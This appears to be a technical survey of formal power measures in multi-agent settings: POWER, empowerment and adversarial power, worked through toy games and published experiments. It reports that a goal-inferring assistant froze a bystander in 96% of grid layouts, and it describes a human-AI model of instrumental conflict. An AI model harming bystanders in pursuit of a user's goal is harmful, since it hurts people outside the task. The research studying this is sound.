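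If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, then player 1's POWER is |2q − 1| and player 2's is |2p − 1|. A player's POWER in this game depends only on how predictable its opponent is. If both players start by always showing heads and player 2 switches to showing heads half the time, player 2's expected reward rises from −1 to 0 but its POWER stays at 1, while player 1's POWER drops from 1 to 0.

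midco and TurnTrout say that as players' strategies improve, their collective POWER tends to fall. midco explains in the comments that improving your own actions has no effect on your POWER but a negative effect on your opponents'. The first half follows from the definition. The second half is not true in general. Suppose player 1 shows heads 90% of the time and player 2 half the time. Their POWERs are 0 and 0.8. If player 2 exploits the bias by always showing tails, its expected reward improves from 0 to 0.8, but it has become predictable, so player 1's POWER rises to 1 and the total rises from 0.8 to 1.8. The theorem fixes the total at equilibrium and gives a lower bound everywhere else. It doesn't imply that each improvement brings the total closer to that bound.

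midco and TurnTrout hope for a more general principle that they call power-scarcity, according to which players in a multi-agent game tend to gain POWER at each other's expense. When a reader asked whether it holds outside constant-sum games, midco answered that this was a conjecture. They also suspect that if all players have identical rewards, each player's POWER adds up to the total it would have in its best case. The gate game with a shared reward for room 4 is a counterexample, unless one adds a condition on the strategies. In its bad equilibrium both agents have POWER 0, because neither can get anything by changing only its own action, although in the best case both would have POWER 1.

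### What one must know about the others

The commenter adamShimi objected that the new definition requires finding out what other players would actually do, which the original intuition about power did not. He said that adding the strategy profile as an input creates a complex new problem of inferring strategies, but acknowledged that midco and TurnTrout partly deal with this by connecting POWER to Nash equilibria. TurnTrout defends the definition by arguing that power in a single-agent problem is measured relative to a situation, the current state, and that in a one-shot game the relevant situation is the other players' strategies.

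TurnTrout's argument gives a good reason to include the strategies in the definition, but it doesn't show how to determine them. Assuming an equilibrium determines them only if there is a single equilibrium or a rule for choosing one. That assumption also makes POWER equal to expected reward, which removes the difference between what a player could get and what it does get. Away from equilibrium, that difference is the main thing POWER adds.

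Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, found it odd that the total is higher when everyone plays worse. He suggested a notion of "useful power", equal to a player's share of the total in a zero-sum game. TurnTrout replied that forcing the total to be constant would be misleading, because it isn't, and that naive intuitions about power are wrong in this case. Kokotajlo's measure is also undefined at equilibrium in matching pennies, where the total is 0. But he was right to be suspicious of the total. The sum of the two POWERs doesn't measure anything the players jointly have, because it adds opportunities they cannot take together. When both players always show heads, each could get 1 if the other kept showing heads, but no outcome gives 1 to both.

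Holding strategies fixed also leaves out the ability to change what others do. TurnTrout gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can force the other to swerve by convincing them that the first driver will tear off their own steering wheel, which is surely a form of power. TurnTrout treats this as outside the definition's scope. In a stochastic game, POWER could count part of it, because tearing off the wheel would be an action that changes the state, and the other driver's fixed policy can specify swerving in the new state.

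TurnTrout has since added a note to the copy of Stavrianos's text on his own website, warning that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifications of an AI's goals. In his view, reward in training mostly affects how the system changes and does not give it a goal. The warning does not affect the theorem, which requires only some numerical description of what each player might want. It matters if one chooses D based on the reward functions that developers use in training.

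### A human and a faster-learning AI

In 2022 other researchers extended POWER to stochastic games with two agents, a human and an AI. Using optimal values for both agents would have required choosing between equilibria, so they fixed the agents' policies in a particular order.

1. The AI starts with a fixed policy of choosing actions at random. For each reward function R_H that the human might have, the researchers compute the human's best policy π_H in this environment. The idea is that the human is learning in a world where no one has built the AI yet.
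2. They freeze π_H. For each reward function R_A that the AI might have, they compute the AI's best response π_A to the frozen human.
3. They let the two policies play against each other and compute the normalised future value that each agent gets, averaging over pairs (R_H, R_A) from a joint distribution.

The order reflects an assumption that AI systems will learn much faster than people, so the human's policy is treated as fixed while the AI learns. The AI's POWER is then ordinary POWER against an opponent whose policy depends on the human's goal but doesn't respond to the AI. The human's POWER measures the value of keeping π_H, which was the best policy before the AI began to act but usually isn't afterwards. It therefore understates what a human who adapted could achieve, and resembles the variant of Turner and colleagues for agents that do not find the best policy.

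The procedure gives each agent a single value without requiring a choice between equilibria, except when equally good policies tie. However, the values depend on the AI's initial policy. The researchers note that the effect can be significant, but they used random actions as the initial policy throughout.

The researchers tested the definition on the grid of nine cells. The two agents could share a cell, so there were 81 joint positions. Each agent had a reward between 0 and 1 for every joint position. The researchers varied the correlation between the two agents' rewards and measured the correlation between their POWERs across the 81 positions.

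With identical rewards, the two agents' POWERs were also identical, because both always received the same reward at the same time. The human's POWER was higher when the AI was in the centre of the grid, where it had more options. The human even had more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.9206) than with the positions reversed (0.9139). The AI knew the human's policy and could adapt to it, so it made better use of the central position on the human's behalf.

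With independent rewards, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was about −0.5. The human now had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. The agents' goals are unrelated, but positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other, a pattern the researchers call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

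This result depends heavily on how the researchers assigned the rewards. The agents could pass through each other, so neither could block the other. But each reward belonged to a joint position, so the human's reward depended directly on where the AI was. Two agents with independent rewards of this kind want different joint positions, and each needs the other's cooperation to reach the one it wants. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, its POWER would have too, and the correlation across the 81 positions would have been exactly 0. The experiment therefore supports a claim only about agents that care where the others end up, which is narrower than its name suggests.

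To find out how much agreement would remove the conflict, the researchers gave the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise, so β was also the correlation between the rewards. The correlation between POWERs reached zero at a β of about 0.2. Each position's POWER under this mixture is β times its value with identical rewards plus (1 − β) times its value with independent rewards. The researchers point out that a different way of producing the same correlation between rewards could give a different curve, so the threshold is specific to this method. They also warn against using the correlation of rewards to measure alignment in practice, because it can be high overall even if the AI's very best outcomes are the human's worst, and an AI that optimises well will go for its best outcomes.

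A commenter raised chess and Go as a difficulty. A player with pieces in the centre of the board seems to have a kind of power that comes from being able to respond to whatever the opponent does, not from being able to pursue many different goals, since the only goal is to win. The lead researcher conceded that the definition is little help here. Its order of moves can represent only a human playing against a far superior AI, not two roughly equal opponents. He suspected that if one player moved at random and the other had varied goals about which pieces to hold, positions with high POWER would often be those that leave a player's pieces free to move. That would still leave out the opponent's skill, which makes the ability to respond valuable.

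Another commenter asked whether two agents with the same goal might still compete because neither could be sure of the other's intentions. The model can't be used to answer this, because the AI knows the human's policy exactly and the human learns its own policy without taking the AI's plans into account.

### POWER in the gate game

In the gate game, suppose the rewards r₁ to r₄ of the four rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Agent 1 knows the rewards when it names a room, and agent 2's behaviour doesn't depend on them. Agent 1's POWER at the start is then the expected reward of its best choice.

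In profile A, naming room 2, 3 or 4 gives on average 85% of that room's reward plus 15% of room 1's, and naming room 1 gives r₁. Agent 1 does best by naming the room with the highest reward, which gives an expected reward of 0.85 × max(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) + 0.15 × r₁. The expected maximum of four uniform draws is 4/5, so POWER is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.755. In profile B, agent 1 can be certain of getting the best of three rooms. The expected maximum of three draws is 3/4, so POWER is 0.75.

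| Agent 2's behaviour | Agent 1's best expected reward | Agent 1's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens the gate | max(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) | 0.8 |
| Profile A | 0.85 × max(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) + 0.15 × r₁ | 0.755 |
| Profile B | max(r₁, r₂, r₃) | 0.75 |
| Always shuts the gate | r₁ | 0.5 |

Agent 1 has slightly more POWER under profile A. If agent 2 shuts the gate with probability p and otherwise opens it, agent 1's POWER is 0.8 − 0.3p, which equals 0.75 when p is 1/6. By this measure, access to the fourth room offsets a one in six chance of ending up in room 1 whatever agent 1 does. The 15% chance in profile A is just below that, so the ranking is close. The ranking also depends on the choice of uniform rewards.

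This calculation does not use agent 1's actual policy. Like the count of rooms, a term for agent 1's own POWER therefore gives it no incentive. Under profile A, the term adds 0.755λ whichever room agent 1 names. This holds in every one-shot game, but not in longer problems such as the hub.

The same term does give agent 2 an incentive. In the earlier example, agent 2 loses 1 if agent 1 gets into room 4. When agent 2 valued the number of rooms that agent 1 could be certain of reaching, it opened the gate for any λ above 1. If it values agent 1's POWER instead, it scores 0.8λ − 1 for opening the gate and 0.75λ for part-opening it, so it opens the gate only if λ is above 20. The fourth room adds 1 to the count but only 0.05 to POWER, because the best of three rooms is usually nearly as good as the best of four.

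## Empowerment, or influence measured in bits

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens, whether or not anyone would want the results. It therefore needs no distribution over the agent's possible goals, unlike POWER, which can rank situations differently when that distribution changes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 and defined it with the mathematics engineers use to calculate how much information a telephone line can carry.

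### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose someone sets a switch that controls a lamp in another room, and an observer can tell the setting by looking at the lamp. If the person turns the switch on half the time, each look gives the observer one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the person turns it on 90% of the time, the observer could usually guess the setting without looking, so each look gives only 0.47 bits on average.

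These figures are entropies. The entropy of a random quantity X measures in bits how uncertain it is:

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The mutual information between an action A and the state S that follows is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

It is never negative, and it is zero when every action the agent might take leads to the same probabilities.

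Now suppose a fault makes the lamp show the wrong state 10% of the time. If the switch is on half the time, the lamp is too, so H(S) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the switch position is still uncertain about the lamp by 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information. A channel is a table of the probability of each outcome for each action, and its capacity is the highest mutual information that any probability distribution over the actions can produce. No other distribution over the switch positions gives more than 0.53 bits, so that is the capacity of the channel from switch to lamp.

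A lamp wired backwards, so that it is on whenever the switch is off, has the full capacity of 1 bit. Capacity therefore depends on whether the switch makes a difference, but not on whether it does what its user expects.

### Fixing actions in advance or adapting them

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its future states. In the original version, the agent takes n actions and only the final state counts:

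empowerment(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ), starting from s.

This version is open-loop, meaning the agent picks the whole sequence before it sees any results. In a deterministic environment, it equals log₂ of the number of different states the agent could end up in. Eight possible end states give 3 bits, and a single one gives 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on the states the agent has already seen. They also count the whole sequence of states instead of only the last. Both changes matter when chance is involved. Suppose a lock is set at random in the first step so that only one of three keys fits. In the second step, the agent sees which key fits and tries one of the three. The right key lets it through the door, and the other two leave it outside.

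- In the open-loop version that counts only whether the agent ends up inside, its empowerment is 0, because each key works one time in three.
- In an open-loop version that also counts which key fitted, its empowerment is 0.92 bits, which it achieves by choosing the keys equally often.
- In the closed-loop version, its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can look at the lock and then decide whether to go through.

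Ordinary mutual information would not work in the closed-loop version, because it doesn't distinguish influencing the world from reacting to it. If an agent watches a coin land and calls out the result, its action shares one bit with the sequence of states, but it has influenced nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which adds up, over the steps, how much the actions so far reveal about the next state to someone who already knows the earlier states:

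I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

The coin-watcher scores zero, since its call comes after the coin has landed.

Counting whole sequences instead of end states can change empowerment even without chance. Consider an agent in a hub with four permanent rooms and three steps to act. It can enter any room at any step or stay in the hub throughout, which makes 13 possible sequences and an empowerment of 3.70 bits. Counting only the five possible end states gives 2.32 bits. The additional 1.38 bits come entirely from the choice of when to enter, which only the first version counts as power.

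### Why the maximum exists

With finitely many states and actions, the probability distributions over action sequences form a closed and bounded set. Mutual information varies continuously over this set, so it attains a maximum. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the same argument covers closed-loop behaviour and directed information. The maximum lies between 0 and T log₂ |A|, where T is the number of steps and |A| the number of actions. Empowerment therefore has exactly one finite value in every state once the other agents' policies are fixed.

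More than one distribution may achieve this value. In profile B of the gate game, naming room 1 and naming room 4 both lead to room 1, so agent 1 can divide probability between them in any way without changing the result. Empowerment is still well defined, because its definition uses only the value.

Empowerment is a property of the agent's situation, and the maximising distribution does not predict what the agent will do. An agent with a goal usually takes the action that best serves it, while the maximising distribution spreads probability widely across actions so that an observer learns as much as possible from the outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that someone who deterministically pursues a known goal generates no directed information. They also prove that empowerment is an upper bound on how much a person's behaviour could reveal about an unknown goal.

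### Other agents as part of the channel

Calculating agent 1's empowerment when agent 2 is present requires averaging the transition probabilities over agent 2's actions, as when finding a best response. Empowerment is then of kind (b), because it depends on the state and the other agents' policies but not on the agent's own policy.

In profile B, agent 1 can produce three different outcomes with certainty, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Profile A takes more work because of the 15% chance that the gate is shut. Suppose agent 1 names one of rooms 2, 3 and 4 with total probability q, divided equally, and otherwise names room 1. Let h(x) be the entropy of an event with probability x. Then

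I = h(0.85q) + 0.85q log₂ 3 − q h(0.15).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about where agent 1 will end up. The last is the uncertainty that remains once one knows which room it named. Setting the derivative to zero gives a q of about 0.76, so agent 1 names all four rooms almost equally often. The maximum is

log₂(1 + 3 × 0.85 × 0.15^(0.15/0.85)) ≈ 1.50 bits.

| Agent 2's behaviour | Agent 1's empowerment | Agent 1's POWER |
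|---|---|---|
| Always opens the gate | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| Profile A | 1.50 bits | 0.755 |
| Profile B | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| Always shuts the gate | 0 bits | 0.5 |

Empowerment therefore ranks B above A, while POWER with uniform rewards ranks A slightly above B. If agent 2 shuts the gate with probability p and otherwise opens it, agent 1's empowerment drops below its value in B once p exceeds about 0.116, and its POWER does so once p exceeds 1/6. The two measures disagree because p is 0.15 in profile A, which lies between these thresholds.

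The disagreement arises because an outcome can be ambiguous. Under A, when agent 1 ends up in room 1, an observer can't tell whether it named room 1 or found the gate shut. Suppose the final state also recorded the gate's position. With probability 0.85 the observer would learn which of four rooms agent 1 had named, and otherwise would learn nothing, so the capacity would be 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 bits. This is more than the 1.58 bits in B, so the ranking would reverse.

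But recording the gate's position would not help agent 1 get into any room, and POWER would stay the same as long as the rewards depended only on the rooms. An empowerment term therefore depends on what the modeller includes in the description of a state, even when the extra detail does not affect what anyone can achieve.

As with POWER, adding agent 1's empowerment to its own utility gives it no incentive in this one-move game, but adding it to agent 2's utility does affect agent 2. In the earlier example, agent 2 loses 1 if agent 1 gets into room 4. With weight λ on agent 1's empowerment, agent 2 scores 2λ − 1 for opening the gate and 1.58λ for part-opening it, so agent 2 opens the gate when λ exceeds about 2.4 per bit. The fourth room accounts for about a fifth of agent 1's empowerment with the gate open, but only a sixteenth of its POWER.

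### Measuring the behaviour actually in use

Maximising over distributions is difficult in large environments, so some researchers instead use the mutual information under the policies the agents actually follow. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* calls this "effective empowerment". It depends on the agent's own policy, so it is of kind (c) and is a very different objective from the maximised version.

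Suppose agent 2 always opens the gate, and agent 1 receives a reward of 1 for room 2 and 0 for the others. If agent 1 always names room 2, its effective empowerment is 0. Naming rooms at random would raise it to 2 bits, although agent 1 has the same options in both cases. A term intended to reward having options would therefore reward acting unpredictably. If agent 1 maximises task reward plus λ times its effective empowerment, it names each room with probability proportional to 2^(reward/λ). At λ = 1, it names room 2 only 40% of the time.

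The experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* avoid this by estimating empowerment from random actions. The user, bystander and assistant shared a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and bystander each walked towards a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. The researchers trained it either to raise the user's estimated empowerment at every step or to help with a goal that it inferred for the user.

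They then measured the bystander's loss against a reference policy:

loss = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the discounted sum of the bystander's empowerment over the states that an episode passes through. The user and bystander followed the same rules in both cases. The reference assistant acted uniformly at random. The trained assistant disempowered the bystander if the loss was above zero.

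The table gives the percentage of 100 randomly generated layouts in which this happened, with standard errors of at most five percentage points.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

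The 96% is the clearest result. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, it already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to intervene. Both objectives were tested on the same layouts, so the harm in this condition depended on what the assistant had learned to pursue.

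The other figures are harder to interpret because they count layouts without measuring how large the losses were. If any loss counts, an assistant whose effects on the bystander were equally likely to be good or bad would disempower it in about half the layouts. Rates of 43% to 61% are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, and rates of 27% and 31% mean that in most layouts the bystander did no worse than with a random assistant.

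Whether an assistant counts as disempowering the bystander also depends on the reference assistant. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that square. A random assistant would sometimes move the box and free the bystander, so compared with that reference, the trained assistant's inaction counts as disempowerment. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, leaving the bystander trapped would not count as a loss.

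The estimate also does not match the formal definition, which includes the trained assistant's policy in the channel. The program instead tries each possible first action for an agent, has everyone act at random after that, and records where the agent is after three steps. The trained assistant's policy affects only which states the program starts from. The assistant can still lower the bystander's score by leaving a box in the way or freezing the bystander. But in another layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. A simulated assistant acting at random would often have moved away, so the estimate may miss part of this kind of obstruction.

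The researchers also trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which agents had to collect a key before reaching a goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's task reward, and equal weighting is only one way to combine the two empowerment terms.

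### Measuring every agent at once

So far, each calculation of empowerment has needed an assumption about how the other agents behave. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) derive that behaviour from the measurement itself. Each agent varies its actions to measure how much it can influence its future, and these variations act as noise in the other agents' measurements. Communications engineers call this an interference channel, in which several transmitters, each with its own receiver, disturb one another's signals.

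The method applies to continuous movement and works as follows.

1. Starting from the current state, the program calculates what would happen over a short period if no agent did anything. It approximates the effects of small actions as linear, which gives a matrix for how each agent's actions would shift each agent's future state.
2. A sensor selects the part of an agent's future state that counts, such as its angle, and adds some random noise.
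3. Each agent draws its trial actions from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, called its probing distribution. A budget limits the total variance of these actions.
4. The program finds the probing distribution that maximises each agent's mutual information, treating the other agents' trial actions as additional noise.

If the sensor reads a single number, the result is

empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference)),

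where all three quantities are variances. The noise and the budget keep the value finite. An agent with a continuous range of actions and a perfect sensor could transmit unlimited information, so the number of bits always depends on how much noise the modeller assumes.

In step 4, every agent's best probing distribution can depend on everyone else's. Shah and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium among these distributions and compute it by iterative water-filling. An agent with several independent directions in which to act divides its budget among them like water poured into a tank, where the floor is higher in noisier directions, so the quietest directions fill first. With noise levels of 1 and 3 and a budget of 4, the water rises to a level of 4, so the agent puts 3 units into the first direction and 1 into the second. The agents take turns doing this until their distributions stop changing.

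This equilibrium need not be unique. Suppose two agents can each act in two directions, with sensor noise of 1 in each direction and a budget of 1. Each unit that one agent puts into a direction adds c units of noise there for the other. If one agent moves some of its budget to one direction, the other's best response is to move c times as much the opposite way, as long as it has enough left. When c is below 1, these adjustments shrink toward zero, and the only equilibrium is for both agents to divide their budgets equally. When c is above 1, there are two more equilibria, in which each agent puts its whole budget into a different direction. At c = 2, each agent's empowerment is 0.32 bits if they divide their budgets equally and 0.5 bits in the other two equilibria. All three equilibria occur in the same state, so the definition would need a rule for choosing one of these values.

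Shah and colleagues rely on Wang (2025), in *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control*, for conditions that guarantee a unique equilibrium. Wang's main condition is that a round of water-filling brings any two starting points closer together. Repeated rounds then converge to the same equilibrium from any starting point. *Fast and Optimal Power Control Games in Multiuser MIMO Networks* (2014) gives a simple sufficient test, that the total normalised interference at each receiver is less than one, which means c is below 1 in the two-agent example.

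These conditions apply to separate channels that each carry one signal, while the matrices of Shah and colleagues can mix signals. *The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm* (Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa, 2008) covers the more general case. An equilibrium always exists there, but it is again guaranteed to be unique only when interference is limited. The limit is stricter if there are some combinations of outputs that no input can produce, which is always true when a channel has more outputs than inputs.

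Shah and colleagues do not report checking any such condition in their simulations, but the problem seems not to arise there because each agent's sensor reads only its own angle. An agent then does best by putting its whole budget into the combination of actions that changes this angle most. Interference from the other agents lowers its empowerment but does not change its best probing distribution, so the equilibrium is unique as long as each agent can influence its own angle.

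### What the empowerment-seeking agents did

One simulation joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic cord. Each agent could turn its own pendulum and tried to reach states where its own empowerment was high. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the cord held the other down. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, although each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent had alone. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead, the other got upright in many cases where it had been too weak before.

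The other simulation was a flock of 125 agents that tended to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment-seeking, they soon all headed the same way, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent sought its own empowerment, the flock formed a band with two streams moving in opposite directions. In a variant with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. These followers aligned with each other, and the leader moved against them.

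Shah and colleagues compare the flock with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to maximize the number of different views they could reach in the future. Those agents aligned and stayed together. The two objectives are based on similar ideas, and Shah and colleagues note that what an agent senses about its future affects the result. Neither simulation of empowerment-seeking included a task reward, so they do not show how a group would trade empowerment against a task.

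The equilibrium in this method is one of probing distributions, not of the agents' behaviour. These distributions only determine a score for each state. To choose a real action, each agent looks for the next state with the highest score, assuming that all the others will do nothing. Since the others do act, its choice need not be a best response to theirs. The benefit is that, when the probing equilibrium is unique, the score depends only on the state and not on how the agents actually behave.

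### Influence on what teammates decide

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure an agent's influence on other agents' decisions instead of on its own future. They define an agent's instrumental empowerment as the most mutual information its action could share with a co-player's next action. They aim to work out from trained policies alone, without rewards, which actions help a team.

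Selmonaj and colleagues motivate their measure with an example in which two players must both reach a target, and one can step on a key that opens a shorter path for the other. The second player then has more options, but it also becomes more certain about what to do. They credit the first player with this increase in certainty, calculated as the fall in entropy of the second player's policy. If the second player was equally likely to take any of four actions, and then takes one with probability 0.85 and the others with probability 0.05 each, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.85 bits and the first player gets credit for 1.15 bits.

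When agents act simultaneously, it is hard to tell whose action caused a change. The researchers therefore replay the actions one at a time in a random order. After each action, they check how it changed the policies of the agents yet to act, then average the changes over many orders and time steps.

They describe the increase in certainty as mutual information, but the two can differ. Mutual information averages over the actions an agent might take and is never negative. A single action can leave a co-player less certain than before, and some of the reported scores are negative.

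In a foraging game where agents had to surround the same apple and load it together, greater certainty about what to do usually went with higher expected reward. When one agent stood below the apple, the others could see where to go. In a game of tag, predators also made the prey more certain about what to do as they approached, but its expected reward fell. In simulated football, teammates made the player with the ball more certain just before one goal, but over 50 matches they had no noticeable average effect on that player's certainty or expected reward.

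Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that increased certainty can reflect either a helpful or a harmful influence. The score can still help someone who knows the game explain what trained agents do. But if it were used as a power term with a positive weight, it would reward an agent both for showing a teammate the way and for chasing an opponent into a corner with only one escape.

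## Power over another agent's reward

POWER and empowerment both measure what an agent can do. Li and Dennis instead measure how much reward a teammate could make an agent lose, using a definition they presented in 2023 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. They wanted a definition that a learning algorithm could optimise, and they do not claim that it is the right definition of power in general.

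### The worst single action

One-step adversarial power is the task utility agent i would lose if agent j replaced its next action with the one that is worst for i, and everyone then went back to their usual policies. Let Qᵢ(s, aⱼ, π) be agent i's expected task utility if j takes action aⱼ in state s while everyone else follows π, and j also follows π from the next state on. Then j's power over i is

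power(i, j | s, π) = Vᵢ(s, π) − min over aⱼ of Qᵢ(s, aⱼ, π).

Checking j's individual actions is enough, because a random mixture of actions can't be worse for i than the worst action in it. The measure is never negative, since Vᵢ is an average of the Qᵢ values and can't be below their minimum. It is finite whenever task utility is finite, and it doesn't require a choice between equilibria, because it uses only the current profile.

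The definition uses task utility, although agent i's full objective will also include a power term. If it used the full objective, power would partly be the ability to affect power, and it might be undefined. Suppose agent 1's reward is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut, and its full utility U is its reward plus w times agent 2's power over it. That power is U − m, where m is the lower of the two values U takes with the gate open and shut. With w = −1, a penalty, the equations have a solution, in which an open gate gives agent 2 a power of 1/2 instead of 1. With w = 1 they have no solution, because the open gate gives U = 1 + U − m, which requires m = 1, and the shut gate gives U = U − m, which requires m = 0. Using task utility avoids this problem for every weight.

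The measure covers only effects on reward. Shah and colleagues describe a different kind of influence, proposed by Jaques and colleagues in 2019, in which an agent earns a reward for its causal effect on other agents' actions, whether or not those agents benefit. In the gate game, agent 2 can have a great deal of power over agent 1's reward, but it has no influence of this second kind because agent 1 names a room without seeing the gate.

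### Penalising the power of others

Li and Dennis subtract this power from the agent's task utility at every step. With N agents, the objective is

Uᵢ(s, π) = Vᵢ(s, π) − λ E[ Σₜ (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ power(i, j | sₜ, π) ],

where t runs over the steps from s to the end of the game and j over the other agents. They argue that this protects an agent against breakdowns, attacks and changes in its teammates' incentives, because the loss from a bad action doesn't depend on why the teammate took it.

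A one-step game called the Attack-Defense game illustrates the trade-off. The game is the same for both players, so one table gives either player's reward.

| A player's own action | Reward if the other plays X or Y | Reward if the other plays Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

X is the productive action, Y is a defence and Z is an attack. On task reward alone, the only equilibrium is for both players to play X. An attacker always gets 0, so neither player has a reason to attack. But a player who plays X would lose its whole reward of 3 if the other attacked, while a player who plays Y would lose nothing. Unless the other player is attacking, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so a player prefers Y once λ is above 1/3.

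In a larger version of the game, players can choose their level of protection. Their five useful actions are worth 3 − 5λ, 2.5 − 2.5λ, 2 − 1.25λ, 1.5 − 0.5λ and 1. As λ rises, the best action changes at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 2/3 and 1, and the player gives up 0.5 of reward each time. This is more gradual than in the hub example, where the agent did either its whole task or none of it.

At λ = 1 in a one-step game with two agents, Vᵢ cancels out and the objective is the minimum of Qᵢ, so the agent maximises its guaranteed value. When λ > 1, the weight on Vᵢ is negative, so between two actions with the same worst case, the agent prefers the one with the lower Vᵢ.

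In longer games, the objective can count the same possible loss many times. If a teammate could spoil a dish worth 20 at any of ten steps, power is 20 at each step and the total is 200, although the agent could lose only 20. The penalty therefore depends on how long the agent is exposed as well as on how much it could lose.

Another problem is that averaging over teammates ignores how concentrated their power is. In another test game, a "divider" places five coins in bins shared with other agents. A coin in a bin shared with one other agent gives the divider a reward of 2 if that agent accepts and nothing if it refuses, and each agent accepts 90% of the time. If the divider shares all five coins with one agent, that agent's power over it is 9 and the other two agents have none. If it shares three coins with one agent and two with another, their powers are 5.4 and 3.6. The average over the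 three agents is 3 in both cases, and the divider's expected reward is 9 in both, so the objective has the same value for both at every λ. Yet Li and Dennis introduced the penalty to prevent concentrations of power. Penalising the maximum instead of the average would favour the split, but they leave the choice of how to combine the powers to future work.

### An agent that is already doing its worst

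Li and Dennis point out that their measure is relative. In one of their example games, player 2 loses 8, 9 or 10 depending only on its own action, so player 1 has no power over player 2. They acknowledge that this may seem odd if all of player 1's actions harm player 2 equally, but in that case the harm is inevitable. They compare the difficulty with that of defining blame.

Under this definition, an agent can have zero power over another agent while already causing it avoidable harm, a case the paper does not discuss. Suppose only room 4 in the gate game gives a reward, which is 1, and agent 1 names that room. In profile A, agent 1's expected reward is 0.85 and would fall to 0 if agent 2 shut the gate, so agent 2's power is 0.85. In profile B, agent 2 always part-opens the gate, which keeps agent 1 out of room 4. Agent 1 already gets 0 and can't get less, so agent 2's power is 0, even though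 agent 2 could let it in.

The table also gives agent 2's power averaged over independent uniform rewards for the four rooms, assuming agent 1 knows the rewards and names the best room available to it.

| Agent 2's behaviour | Power over agent 1 if only room 4 pays | Average power over agent 1 with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens the gate | 1 | 0.3 |
| Profile A | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| Profile B | 0 | 0.25 |
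| Always shuts the gate | 0 | 0 |

The middle column also equals agent 1's expected reward, because agent 1's worst case is always 0. The last column equals agent 1's POWER minus 1/2, because shutting the gate sends agent 1 to room 1, which is worth 1/2 on average. So in this game, anything that raises agent 1's POWER also raises agent 2's power over it, because agent 1 then loses more when the gate is shut.

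One way to recognise agent 2's power in profile B is to count its ability to help as well as to harm. If agent 1 names room 4, the difference between the best and worst that agent 2 could do for agent 1 is 1 in both profiles. Another way is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without agent 2. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) collects definitions from social science, including one by Randall Bartlett that takes this approach. Bartlett defines one actor's power over another as its ability to change the other's decisions or welfare from what they would have been if the first had not existed or acted.

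*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* also starts from what a person could achieve without the AI. It compares this with what the person can guarantee whatever the AI does, so the AI's present conduct doesn't affect the result. If the gate would be open without agent 2, agent 1 could get 1 alone but can guarantee only 0 with agent 2 present, a loss of 1 under both A and B. If the gate would be shut without agent 2, the loss is 0, so the result depends on the baseline. Li and Dennis's measure starts from current behaviour, so it doesn't need this kind of baseline but can't detect harm that is already happening.

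### Rewarding or penalising the agent that holds the power

Li and Dennis put the penalty in the objective of the agent that is exposed to others. They do not consider putting the measure in the objective of the agent that holds the power, where it behaves very differently.

In a one-step game, agent j can't affect the minimum in the definition, because the minimum already replaces j's action with the one worst for i. So j can raise its power over i only by raising Vᵢ. If j wants this kind of power and has no other reward, it will treat i as well as it can, which in the gate game means opening the gate. If j wants to avoid having power, it will shut the gate, because i then has nothing left for j to take away.

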